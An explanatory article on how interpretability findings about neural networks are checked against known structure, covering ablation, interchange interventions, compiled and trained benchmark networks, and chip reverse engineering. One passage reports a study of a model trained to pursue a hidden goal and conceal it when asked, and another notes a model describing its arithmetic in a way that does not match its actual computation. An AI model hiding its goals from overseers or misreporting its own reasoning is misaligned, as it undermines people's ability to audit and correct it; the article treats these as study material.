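# How to validate recovered high-level structure in trained neural networks against ground truth

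## What is recovered, and what it can be checked against

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers work backwards from those numbers to a simpler account of the computation, called a recovered structure. Validation means testing whether that account is true. Ideally, the test uses ground truth, which is structure that someone knows independently of the method being tested, usually because they built it in.

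Validation is necessary because an account can be convincing, and can predict a network's outputs, while describing a computation the network does not perform. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude correctly adds 36 and 59, and when asked how, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model instead uses two paths, one that approximates the sum and one that computes the last digit, and combines them to get 95. The schoolbook account also predicts 95, so checking answers would not show that it is wrong.

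Specialists can also disagree about which algorithm a network has learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a short list). They concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup with lists of five and six items and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. On their account, neurons sort permutations into classes, such as those that put item 5 in first place, and the network identifies the answer from the classes it belongs to. They found that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and they could not reproduce the rest. Interventions gave them better grounds for choosing between the two. When they replaced each neuron's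 activation function with the absolute value, the network's error fell, which only the class account predicts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. They also converted explanations into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They reasoned that a good explanation should make such a proof shorter or its guarantee tighter. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-item permutations. Proofs based on the two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. All of this work concerned networks with a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

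Looking sensible is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that two popular tools, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), give plausible interpretations even of untrained networks with random weights. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. An SAE is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

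### The parts of a network

A network's weights are numbers learned during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Most of the work discussed here concerns transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer splits its input into tokens (letters, words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers.

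Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. Its individual units are called neurons.

Heads and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every component takes its input from the total and adds its output back. In a network with two layers, the final total is

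h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where e is the initial encoding of the token, a₁ and a₂ are the summed outputs of the attention heads in each layer, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLP layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this sum as central to the field, because it lets an analyst split a computation into contributions from separate components.

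Since the total carries forward, a head in the first layer can affect any later component directly. The computational graph represents components as nodes, with an edge between two of them wherever the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network, and the choice matters a good deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five language models of two to four billion parameters. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when each node was a head or an MLP layer, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each node was a single MLP neuron.

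### Circuit, features and algorithm

A small example helps separate the things analysts recover. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to output the most frequent letter of a string, such as "b" for "aabbb". In simplified form, attention computes a histogram of the letters (0.4 for a, 0.6 for b, 0 for c), these shares become the letters' scores, and the network outputs the letter with the highest score.

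A circuit is the part of the computational graph that carries out the behaviour. Here it might consist of the token encodings, one attention head and the output step, without any other heads or MLP layers. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in its activations. One example is the share of letters that are b. The algorithm is the procedure, which here is to count the letters and report the most common one.

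An analyst can get one of these right and another wrong. Suppose someone finds the correct head but thinks it outputs the letter with the longest unbroken run, when it actually outputs the most common letter. Both rules give "b" on "aabbb". A string like "ababacc" exposes the error, because "a" is the most common letter but "c" has the longest run. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore require a full explanation to specify the algorithm, where the network runs it, and how activations map to the algorithm's variables.

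Very different graphs can also implement the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues translated two of their letter-counting networks, one with a single layer and one with four, into equivalent programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. After the team pruned whatever had no causal effect on the output, both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Such a program covers strings of any length, whereas a circuit usually describes inputs of one length and format.

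### What can serve as an answer key

The kinds of ground truth available for checking recovered structure differ widely in what they can establish, and the strongest is structure compiled into the weights. Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. If the program counts letters and an interpretability method reports that the network searches for runs of repeated letters, the method is wrong. A correct report doesn't show that the method would work on an ordinary network, because compiled networks are unusually tidy. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that features never overlap in the same activations.

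Researchers can instead impose a circuit during training by penalising the network whenever its internal behaviour departs from the chosen design. The weights then look much more like those of an ordinary network, but the ground truth is slightly less certain because training enforces the design only on what it tests. In the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained, replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect on the output, but replacing them with zeros did for some components. The team acknowledges that its circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate. If a method's result doesn't match the imposed circuit, that is still strong evidence against the method.

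Researchers can get a weaker form of ground truth by training a behaviour into a model without specifying the mechanism. Anthropic studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to appease the biases of reward models (the auxiliary models that score outputs during training). The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but interpretability methods found features for it. Because researchers know the goal is there, they can reject an audit that finds nothing amiss, but they can't check whether a recovered circuit is correct, because nobody knows which components carry the goal.

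Circuits published by human experts are more detailed but less certain to be correct. The most studied one explains how GPT-2, an early language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Such circuits are themselves findings of interpretability research. If a new method disagrees with one, either could be wrong, and if they agree, both may have missed the same thing. The choice of reference circuits can also change how methods compare. Gupta and colleagues note that two automatic discovery methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, performed about equally well in earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand. On 16 networks with imposed circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

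The remaining reference is the network's own outputs, which are always available but provide the weakest check. Comparing an account's predictions with them can rule out an account that predicts the wrong output, but can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same outputs. For example, a network could find the most common letter in a string by counting each letter, or by sorting the string and finding the longest run. If both procedures break ties the same way, they give the same answer for every string. Huang and colleagues use an output test, accepting a program if it matches the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs. Their evidence is stronger than that figure suggests because they derived the programs from the weights rather than only fitting them to the outputs.

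### Ablation

For most large language models, no one has a better ground truth than a circuit identified by an expert. Analysts can still learn more than they could from the outputs alone by changing activations during a run and observing what happens. The simplest change is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The table applies the three common choices of value to the head that computes the histogram of "aabbb".

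| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Zero | Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | The average over many strings in which the three letters are equally common | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Resampling | The head's output on another string, "abccc" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Zero is an arbitrary value, and no string has a histogram of zeros, so zeroing it gives later components an input unlike anything that occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes the problem to the residual stream, through which zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can still disturb later components that are relevant. In its experiments, zero ablation required larger circuits to maintain good performance.

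Mean ablation and resampling keep activations closer to their normal range but remove less information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that both delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference string has five letters, anything the head conveys about length survives the ablation, so the test cannot detect whether that information matters. An average may also match no real input. In the table, the average shares are one third each, which no five-letter string can have. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but describes it as a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent.

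### Interchange interventions

Resampling is a more precise test when the analyst has a specific algorithm in mind, because the algorithm predicts the new output. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on one input (the base) but sets chosen internal values to what they would be on another input (the source). The analyst then makes the matching change in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

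If the base is "aabbb" and the source is "abccc", swapping only the share of b gives the algorithm 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0 for c, so it outputs "a". Without the swap, it outputs "b" for the base and "c" for the source. If the network also switches to "a", that is good evidence that the chosen activations hold the share of b and that the network uses it as the algorithm does.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If an analyst tries 200 swaps and the outputs match in 190, the IIA is 190/200, or 95%. This figure depends on which pairs the analyst drew, and it does not mean that the algorithm explains 95% of the network. Swapping the share of b between two strings with the same share should change nothing, so a match there is weak evidence for the algorithm. If 120 of the 200 swaps leave the algorithm's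 output unchanged, and all ten failures fall among the other 80, the network and the algorithm agree on 70 of those 80, or 87.5%.

IIA can reveal faults that no output test would find. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes "x and y" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two internal units,

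u = 0.45x + 0.05y and v = 0.05x + 0.5y

and outputs "true" when u + v exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that u stores x, v stores y, and the network checks that both are true.

When the network runs on the base x = 0, y = 1, v is 0.5. Suppose u is then given its value from the source x = 1, y = 0, which is 0.45. According to the explanation, u and v now both represent "true", so the output should be "true". But they sum to 0.95, which is below the network's threshold, so it outputs "false". Each unit's value also depends slightly on the other input, and the network needs those small contributions to reach the threshold. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. One more training step, on one of the failed swaps, raised the IIA to 100%.

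Larger networks rarely reach a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and researchers estimate it from a random sample of input pairs because there are too many to test. Even a perfect score does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that achieved it on the same tiny network.

### Faithfulness and recovery

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually evaluate a recovered circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's output when they ablate everything outside it. On the IOI task, they often measure that output as the gap between the network's scores for the right name and the wrong one. If the gap is 3.0 in the full network and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

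Recovery measures how closely the recovered structure matches the ground truth, so the ground truth must be known. If the true circuit has ten edges and the recovered circuit contains eight of them plus four others, then two edges are missing and four are wrong, regardless of how faithful the recovered circuit is.

Neither score implies the other. Offering the entire network as the circuit gives perfect faithfulness but doesn't identify which components matter. A circuit can also miss a true component that matters only on rare inputs and still score well if the test set lacks those inputs. A true circuit, meanwhile, can score badly if the ablation itself does damage, as replacing activations with zeros can. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method shift faithfulness scores considerably, so a score partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

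Li and Subramani's results show that causal importance does not establish recovery. For most of their tasks, ablating the circuit they had found reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, so the circuit's components evidently mattered. But when they applied two discovery methods to the same model and task, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 (components in both circuits, divided by components in either). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The two methods cannot both have recovered the true circuit in full, and without ground truth nobody can tell which came closer.

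## Recovering a chip's design from its logic gates

Chip reverse engineering is a useful model for validation because the original design is often available. Researchers can take a published design, reduce it to its logic gates, recover a readable design from the gates, and compare the result with the original.

Engineers usually describe a digital chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), in terms of registers, arithmetic and control. A register holds a value, such as a 32-bit number, in a group of flip-flops that store one bit each. Synthesis software then converts the RTL description into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and flip-flops and the wires between them. A gate computes a simple function of bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only when its inputs differ.

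### What synthesis removes

Adding two one-bit numbers, a and b, takes a single "+" in RTL. In a netlist, an XOR gate computes the sum bit s and an AND gate computes the carry bit c. Treating the bits as ordinary numbers gives

s = a + b − 2ab and c = ab, so s + 2c = a + b

In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use identities like this to prove that a set of gates performs arithmetic. But nothing in the netlist marks these two gates as an adder, and an adder for 32-bit numbers needs many more gates.

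According to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß et al., 2019), a netlist lacks meaningful names, module boundaries and module hierarchy. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus et al., 2023) adds that synthesis discards information about which bits form a number and in what order. Synthesis can also merge logic from different modules and duplicate gates, so two identical operations in the RTL may look very different in the netlist. The gates still compute what the RTL specifies, but an analyst has to recover how the design was organised.

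### From gates back to RTL

Analysts often begin by grouping flip-flops into registers. *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this step, called DANA. The tool reduces the netlist to a map of which flip-flops feed which others, leaving out the gates between them. It starts with every flip-flop in its own group, then merges and splits groups according to characteristics such as shared control signals and shared sources or destinations. Unrelated registers may share a reset signal, for example, so no single characteristic is reliable. DANA therefore tries many combinations, takes a vote among the resulting groupings, and repeats until the result stops changing.

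The next step is to find operators such as addition. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) does this for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users configure after manufacture. These chips have dedicated carry units, which synthesis links into chains to do arithmetic. The software follows each chain, works out the logic feeding it, and looks for a match in a library of known operations. Klix and colleagues also had to recover the order of the bits. They used the fact that the lowest bit of a number can affect every bit of a sum, while the highest bit usually affects only one.

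Software can then write the registers and operators out as RTL. Narayanan and colleagues report that their tools assigned between 34% and 100% of a netlist's elements to a known operation or module. This measures coverage, so a tool that labelled every gate "adder" would score 100%. In *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier work for reporting coverage without showing how much of it was correct. They also warned against counting the registers a tool finds, because a tool that wrongly merges two registers might get credit for finding both.

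### Scoring a recovered grouping

Meade and colleagues proposed normalised mutual information (NMI) instead. It compares two groupings of the same items and ranges from 0 (the recovered grouping provides no information about the true one) to 1 (the groupings are identical).

Suppose the true registers are {1–4} and {5–8}, and a tool recovers {1–4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. The entropy of a grouping is the average information, in bits, needed to specify which group a randomly chosen flip-flop belongs to. The true grouping has two equal halves, so its entropy is 1 bit. The recovered groups contain a half, a quarter and a quarter of the flip-flops, which gives

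½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Mutual information measures how much the recovered group reveals about the true one. Here, knowing the recovered group always settles which true register a flip-flop belongs to, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit. NMI is twice the mutual information divided by the sum of the entropies:

NMI = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8

Albartus and colleagues also report purity, the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common true register in their recovered group. The table gives both scores for four possible answers.

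| Recovered groups | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy of recovered groups (bits) | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1–4}, {5–8} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1–4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Every flip-flop alone | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1–8} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third row is a problem because a tool that groups nothing still gets an NMI of 0.5. That score can be higher on real chips. Meade and colleagues tested an encryption core with 6,720 flip-flops and a true entropy of 5.36, apparently calculated with natural logarithms. Putting each flip-flop in its own group would score 2 × 5.36 / (5.36 + ln 6,720), or about 0.76. One of the team's methods also averaged 0.76 on this core, so its score doesn't show that it did better than grouping nothing.

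Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that NMI is biased in general. When they tested popular algorithms for finding communities in networks, the bias significantly affected which one looked best. Anyone reporting NMI should at least report the score of a trivial grouping too.

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open designs, each synthesised for both an FPGA and a custom chip. Most results had NMI and purity above 0.90. Two of the lower scores show why both measures are useful. For a DES encryption chip design, NMI was 0.84 but purity was only 0.48, because DANA had merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit registers into one 120-bit group. For the custom-chip version of a SHA-3 design, which computes digital fingerprints of data, purity was 0.99 but NMI was 0.67, because DANA had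 split one large register into pieces.

Both results were still of some use. All 16 rounds of the DES calculation were visible in the output, and when the team told DANA which register sizes to expect, both DES scores rose to 0.98. The test with this hint is fair only if an analyst studying an unknown chip would also know which register sizes to expect.

The answer key is also debatable. The team describes it as an approximation, made by grouping flip-flops by their names in the original design, which they hid from DANA. In another test, they inferred that a security chip had a 512-bit message register, but the official specification describes sixteen 32-bit registers. Meade and colleagues also caution that more than one grouping may be defensible as the true one.

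### Equivalence and abstraction

An analyst who has written complete RTL can compare its behaviour with the netlist's, even if the original RTL is missing. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) used three checks to evaluate RTL written by AI models. Random simulation came first because it exposes obvious mistakes quickly, but it can miss rare ones. For example, an error that occurs for only one value of a 32-bit input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of appearing in each random trial.

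The second check was formal equivalence, a proof that the RTL and the netlist give identical outputs after a reset for every possible sequence of inputs. This rules out rare errors too, but a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist also passes, and it explains nothing. The team therefore added a compression measure:

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the RTL) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

R is the percentage reduction in Boolean operators, which act on individual bits (such as AND and XOR), from the netlist to the recovered RTL. If a netlist has 500 of these operators and the RTL replaces most of them with arithmetic, leaving 50, then R = 90%. A gate-level copy has R = 0. The team counted a recovery as successful if the RTL was provably equivalent to the netlist and R exceeded 60%.

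By this standard, a system that divided each netlist among several AI agents succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, while giving a model the whole netlist at once succeeded on 6. A combination counted as a success if any attempt worked. Counted individually, 88 of 119 runs with the divided netlist succeeded, compared with 7 of 152 replies to the standard whole-netlist prompt. The divided system's extra checking and computation do not seem to explain the gap, since an agent given the whole netlist, the same checker and a comparable budget succeeded in only 3 of 21 sessions.

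R also has weaknesses, since RTL that lists the output for every input can avoid Boolean operators and score 100%. In the team's proven results, tables and similar constructs accounted for at most 9% of the netlist's gates. The team also fixed the 60% threshold before the main runs and never showed R to the models. The divided approach stayed ahead at every threshold from 30% to 80%.

The models might also have remembered public designs instead of working them out. To test this, the team altered a public serial controller in four places, so that its original RTL would fail the equivalence check. Given the whole netlist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the original in 4 of 5 replies, but for the altered version it returned gate-level copies in all 5, which suggests it had relied on memory. On an audio interface, Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered an altered version in all 10 replies, so recall cannot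 explain its success. Changing how the interface's registers encoded their values, without changing its behaviour, cut Haiku's success from 10 of 10 replies to 1, so it had evidently relied on regularities in the netlist.

Efe and colleagues also tested whether higher compression made a design easier to understand. Haiku answered 19 questions about 42 equivalent versions of one small design. Its accuracy was 44% on versions with R below 20% and 82–87% on those with R of 40% or more. It scored 79% on the designer's RTL. This is good evidence that R measures something useful, although it comes from one model and one design.

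*RTLREX* separates equivalence from abstraction more explicitly. Tang and colleagues count a result as valid if it is provably equivalent to the original, and as a high-level recovery only if code review also confirms that it works with words or numbers instead of single bits. For netlists, they also require a 70% reduction in a measure of code complexity. Their system met both standards on all 30 netlists. It also produced valid RTL for all 100 truth tables (complete lists of inputs and outputs), but only 80 were high-level recoveries, and the other 20 were correct formulas about individual bits. Code review can catch a compact but unhelpful answer that would pass under R, but it relies on a reviewer's judgement.

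One case from Tang and colleagues shows how small a remaining error can be. The system had nearly recovered a design but had not determined whether an intermediate sum was signed. Tests at the boundary showed that it was, since a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output but a sum of 512 contributed −512. Tang and colleagues also note that an earlier tool reported equivalence whenever its checker ran out of time without finding a counterexample. They record such cases as unknown.

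A completed proof still depends on what the analyst assumes about the gates. If an analyst mistakes an AND gate for an OR gate, RTL that computes "a or b" will be provably equivalent to the netlist as the analyst reads it, while the chip computes "a and b". Efe and colleagues tested recovery with false gate labels and found that proofs could not confirm which reading was right. The true reading gave the most compact RTL among those they tried, but the margin was too small for compactness to settle the question.

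A proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the recovered RTL is what the designer wrote, since different procedures can give the same outputs. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants usable RTL, but it matters to someone asking which procedure a system uses.

### Using a known design to support an unknown one

In practice, analysts usually have no original design to check against. Klix and colleagues faced this problem with Maggie, Apple's name for the FPGA that controls vibration feedback in the iPhone 7. They assigned 83% of its gates to larger structures and wrote a program reproducing its algorithm, but could not compare either with Apple's design.

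They therefore applied a generalised version of their methods to an open signal-processing design, a Hilbert transformer. DANA grouped its registers with an NMI of 1.00, and the recovered bit orders were all correct. A signal-processing expert who did not know what the design was drew a block diagram from the recovered program, and it largely matched the official one. Klix and colleagues argue that this success supports the Maggie result.

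The support is limited because performance varied between designs. In the team's wider benchmarks, the improved DANA had an NMI of 0.99 on the same Hilbert transformer but only 0.81 on an edge detector, another signal-processing design for the same FPGA family. We therefore can't predict its score on Maggie just from knowing that Maggie processes signals. Maggie was also about five times as large as the Hilbert transformer (5,046 gates against 1,044), and its control logic was so interwoven that the team often could not separate it even by hand. The original analysis of Maggie also involved many manual decisions that the later test did not repeat.

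The best evidence about Maggie came from recordings of signals entering and leaving the chip in a working phone. The team checked that their program reproduced the recorded outputs. Serious errors in the recovered registers would probably have caused mismatches. However, the recordings cover only the inputs that occurred, and they cannot confirm each internal grouping. Testing the recovery method on several known designs of similar size and complexity would be more informative than testing it on one, because the spread of scores would indicate how wrong the result for Maggie might be.

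### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The chip tools work partly because their makers know what to look for. Jonas and Kording tried methods that do not assume a chip contains registers or adders in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it started three video games. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors (the switches that make up gates) and could record or alter any of them.

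First, they disabled transistors one at a time, much as researchers ablate parts of a neural network, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of 186 others stopped only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it didn't reveal what any of them did.

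Correlations were no more reliable. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of those examined was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps intermediate results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

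The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely matched the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording found these matches by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and without that list all six patterns would have been unexplained.

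None of the methods recovered the chip's main organisation, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and directs registers and an arithmetic unit to carry it out. More data would not have solved this, since the simulation already provided complete data. Jonas and Kording suggest that experiments isolating a single computation and methods that search for hierarchy would have helped. They also note that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them, which is how the netlist tools succeed. Their test shows that a method can find genuine patterns in a system and still miss how it works. It does not show that better methods would fail, because it covered only the start of three games and used fairly standard analyses.

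### From chips to trained networks

Much of this experience applies directly to neural networks. Validation needs to measure simplicity as well as agreement, because a whole network offered as its own circuit would pass a test of agreement alone, just as a gate-level copy of a netlist would. Testing a method first on a system whose structure is known is also sensible, provided that system resembles the one of interest.

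The biggest difference between a chip and a trained network is that the network has no designer. A chip's designer decided which flip-flops form a register, and a validator can look up that decision. Training leaves no such record, and there may be no single correct way to divide an ordinary network into parts. Compiled networks avoid this problem, but ordinary networks learn their own solutions, which may not be in any library of known components. Engineers reuse parts such as adders and counters, whereas specialists studying networks trained to combine permutations have proposed different algorithms for the same task.

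Networks also lack exact gates. Researchers know a network's arithmetic precisely, but its components work with continuous quantities, and a short explanation usually only approximates what they do. Researchers can therefore rarely prove exact equivalence, so they settle for weaker guarantees, such as the minimum accuracies that Wu and colleagues proved for small networks. NMI would also need adapting to score recovered features, because the form used with DANA's answer key relies on each flip-flop belonging to exactly one register, whereas a neuron can help represent several features at once.

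## Building networks whose structure is known

Ordinary training leaves no record of the structure a network learns, so researchers who need ground truth often build the network themselves. They can write a program and compile it into weights, or train a network under constraints that force it to use a chosen circuit. Researchers can use both kinds of network to test methods that recover circuits or algorithms. To test feature-finding methods, they often use artificial activations instead.

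### Compiling a program into weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. A RASP program works on sequences, with one value at each position. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. For example, it can turn the string "xacx" into 1, 0, 0, 1 by marking every x. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The select step specifies which positions each position reads from, and the aggregate step averages the values at those positions.

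If every position selects itself and all earlier positions, averaging the markers 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, the share of letters so far that are x. The length of a program's longest chain of operations indicates how many layers a transformer needs to run it. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks, RASP helped predict how many layers and heads the transformers needed. This suggests that RASP describes reasonably well what transformers can do, but not that trained transformers use the same programs.

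Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, explain how their compiler works. It processes the x-counting program in six steps:

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph, in which the letters feed the marking operation and the markers feed the averaging operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce. The markers, for instance, can only be 0 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Marking becomes an MLP and averaging becomes an attention head.
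4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting network has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve dimensions encode the input, one holds the marker and one holds the running share. Each layer must contain both attention and an MLP, but the computation uses only the MLP in the first layer and the attention head in the second. A correct circuit includes these two parts and leaves out the first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP.

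Step 5 makes the answer key exact, but it also makes compiled networks unusually tidy. Ordinary networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so a method that works only when every variable has its own dimensions could do well on compiled networks and fail on ordinary ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to fix this by compressing the residual stream. They froze the network's other weights and trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalizing changes to the final output or the output of any layer. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Compressing it to 8 mostly kept the marker and the running share in separate dimensions, but removed the encodings of irrelevant letters and made the encodings of position overlap.

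Compression preserved the structure of a number-sorting network less well. The compressed network's accuracy was almost perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original network stored each number's position in the sorted order by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity. The RASP program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly.

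### Training a network to follow a circuit

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021, offers another way to get realistic weights. The designer chooses an algorithm and decides which components of a new network should hold each of the algorithm's variables. The designer then trains the network by making the same interchange intervention in it and in the algorithm, and penalizing differences between their outputs.

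Let A be the algorithm, N the network, b the base input and s the source input. V is a variable in the algorithm, and Π(V) is the set of components assigned to it. N(b; C ← s) means the network's output on b when components C take the values they would have on s. The IIT loss, summed over pairs of inputs, is

L_IIT = Σ Loss[A(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s)]

where Loss measures the difference between two outputs, for example as a squared error.

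This loss can be zero even when components outside the circuit affect the output, because training never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit component outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. When x = 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If the circuit component takes its value from x = 4 instead, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. The IIT loss is zero for every pair of inputs. But if only the component that outputs x takes its value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

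Strict interchange intervention training adds a strictness loss to close the gap:

L_strict = Σ Loss[y(b), N(b; U ← s)]

Here y(b) is the correct output for the base input and U is a component outside the circuit. In the example, the correct output is 5 and the network gives 8, so the squared error is 9. Training also includes a behaviour loss, Σ Loss[y(b), N(b)], which penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

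Even with the strictness loss, outside components can still make a constant contribution. If one always outputs 7 and a later component subtracts 7, no interchange intervention will reveal this contribution because it is the same for every input, but replacing the 7 with zero would change the answer.

The original method also swapped only one outside component at a time, so one component could mask the effect of swapping another. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues gave each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped and made all the chosen swaps at once. Single swaps still matter because simultaneous swaps can cancel out. In the 3x + 2 network, taking the values of both outside components from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which hides the fault.

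### InterpBench

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. They say 85 follow circuits from compiled RASP programs and one follows a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The tasks include detecting spam from keywords, removing repeated tokens and checking whether numbers are prime.

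Compiled transformers usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The team gave the new ones up to four, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit, and assigned the circuit's heads to random positions within the matching layer. The IOI network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit is a simplified version of the one experts proposed for GPT-2, in which one step detects the repeated name, another passes it on and a third raises the scores of the other names. Because the team assigned each step to a whole layer, the ground truth does not specify which heads in that layer carry it out.

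The team trained the 16 main networks until they reached 100% on held-out inputs for both interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and strict IIA, the share of interventions outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most of the 69 networks added later fall slightly short on at least one measure. For example, a network that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and a strict IIA of 99.62%.

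As a further check, the team measured each component's node effect, which is the share of interchange interventions on it that change the network's answer. Networks trained without the strictness loss had several components outside the circuit with large effects. With the loss, no outside component in the 16 main networks had an effect above 0.09, while most circuit components had effects close to 1. One exception was a circuit component with an effect of 0.00, in a network that copies its input. A discovery method that left this component out would score lower, although the output didn't depend on it in this test.

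### Checking the answer key

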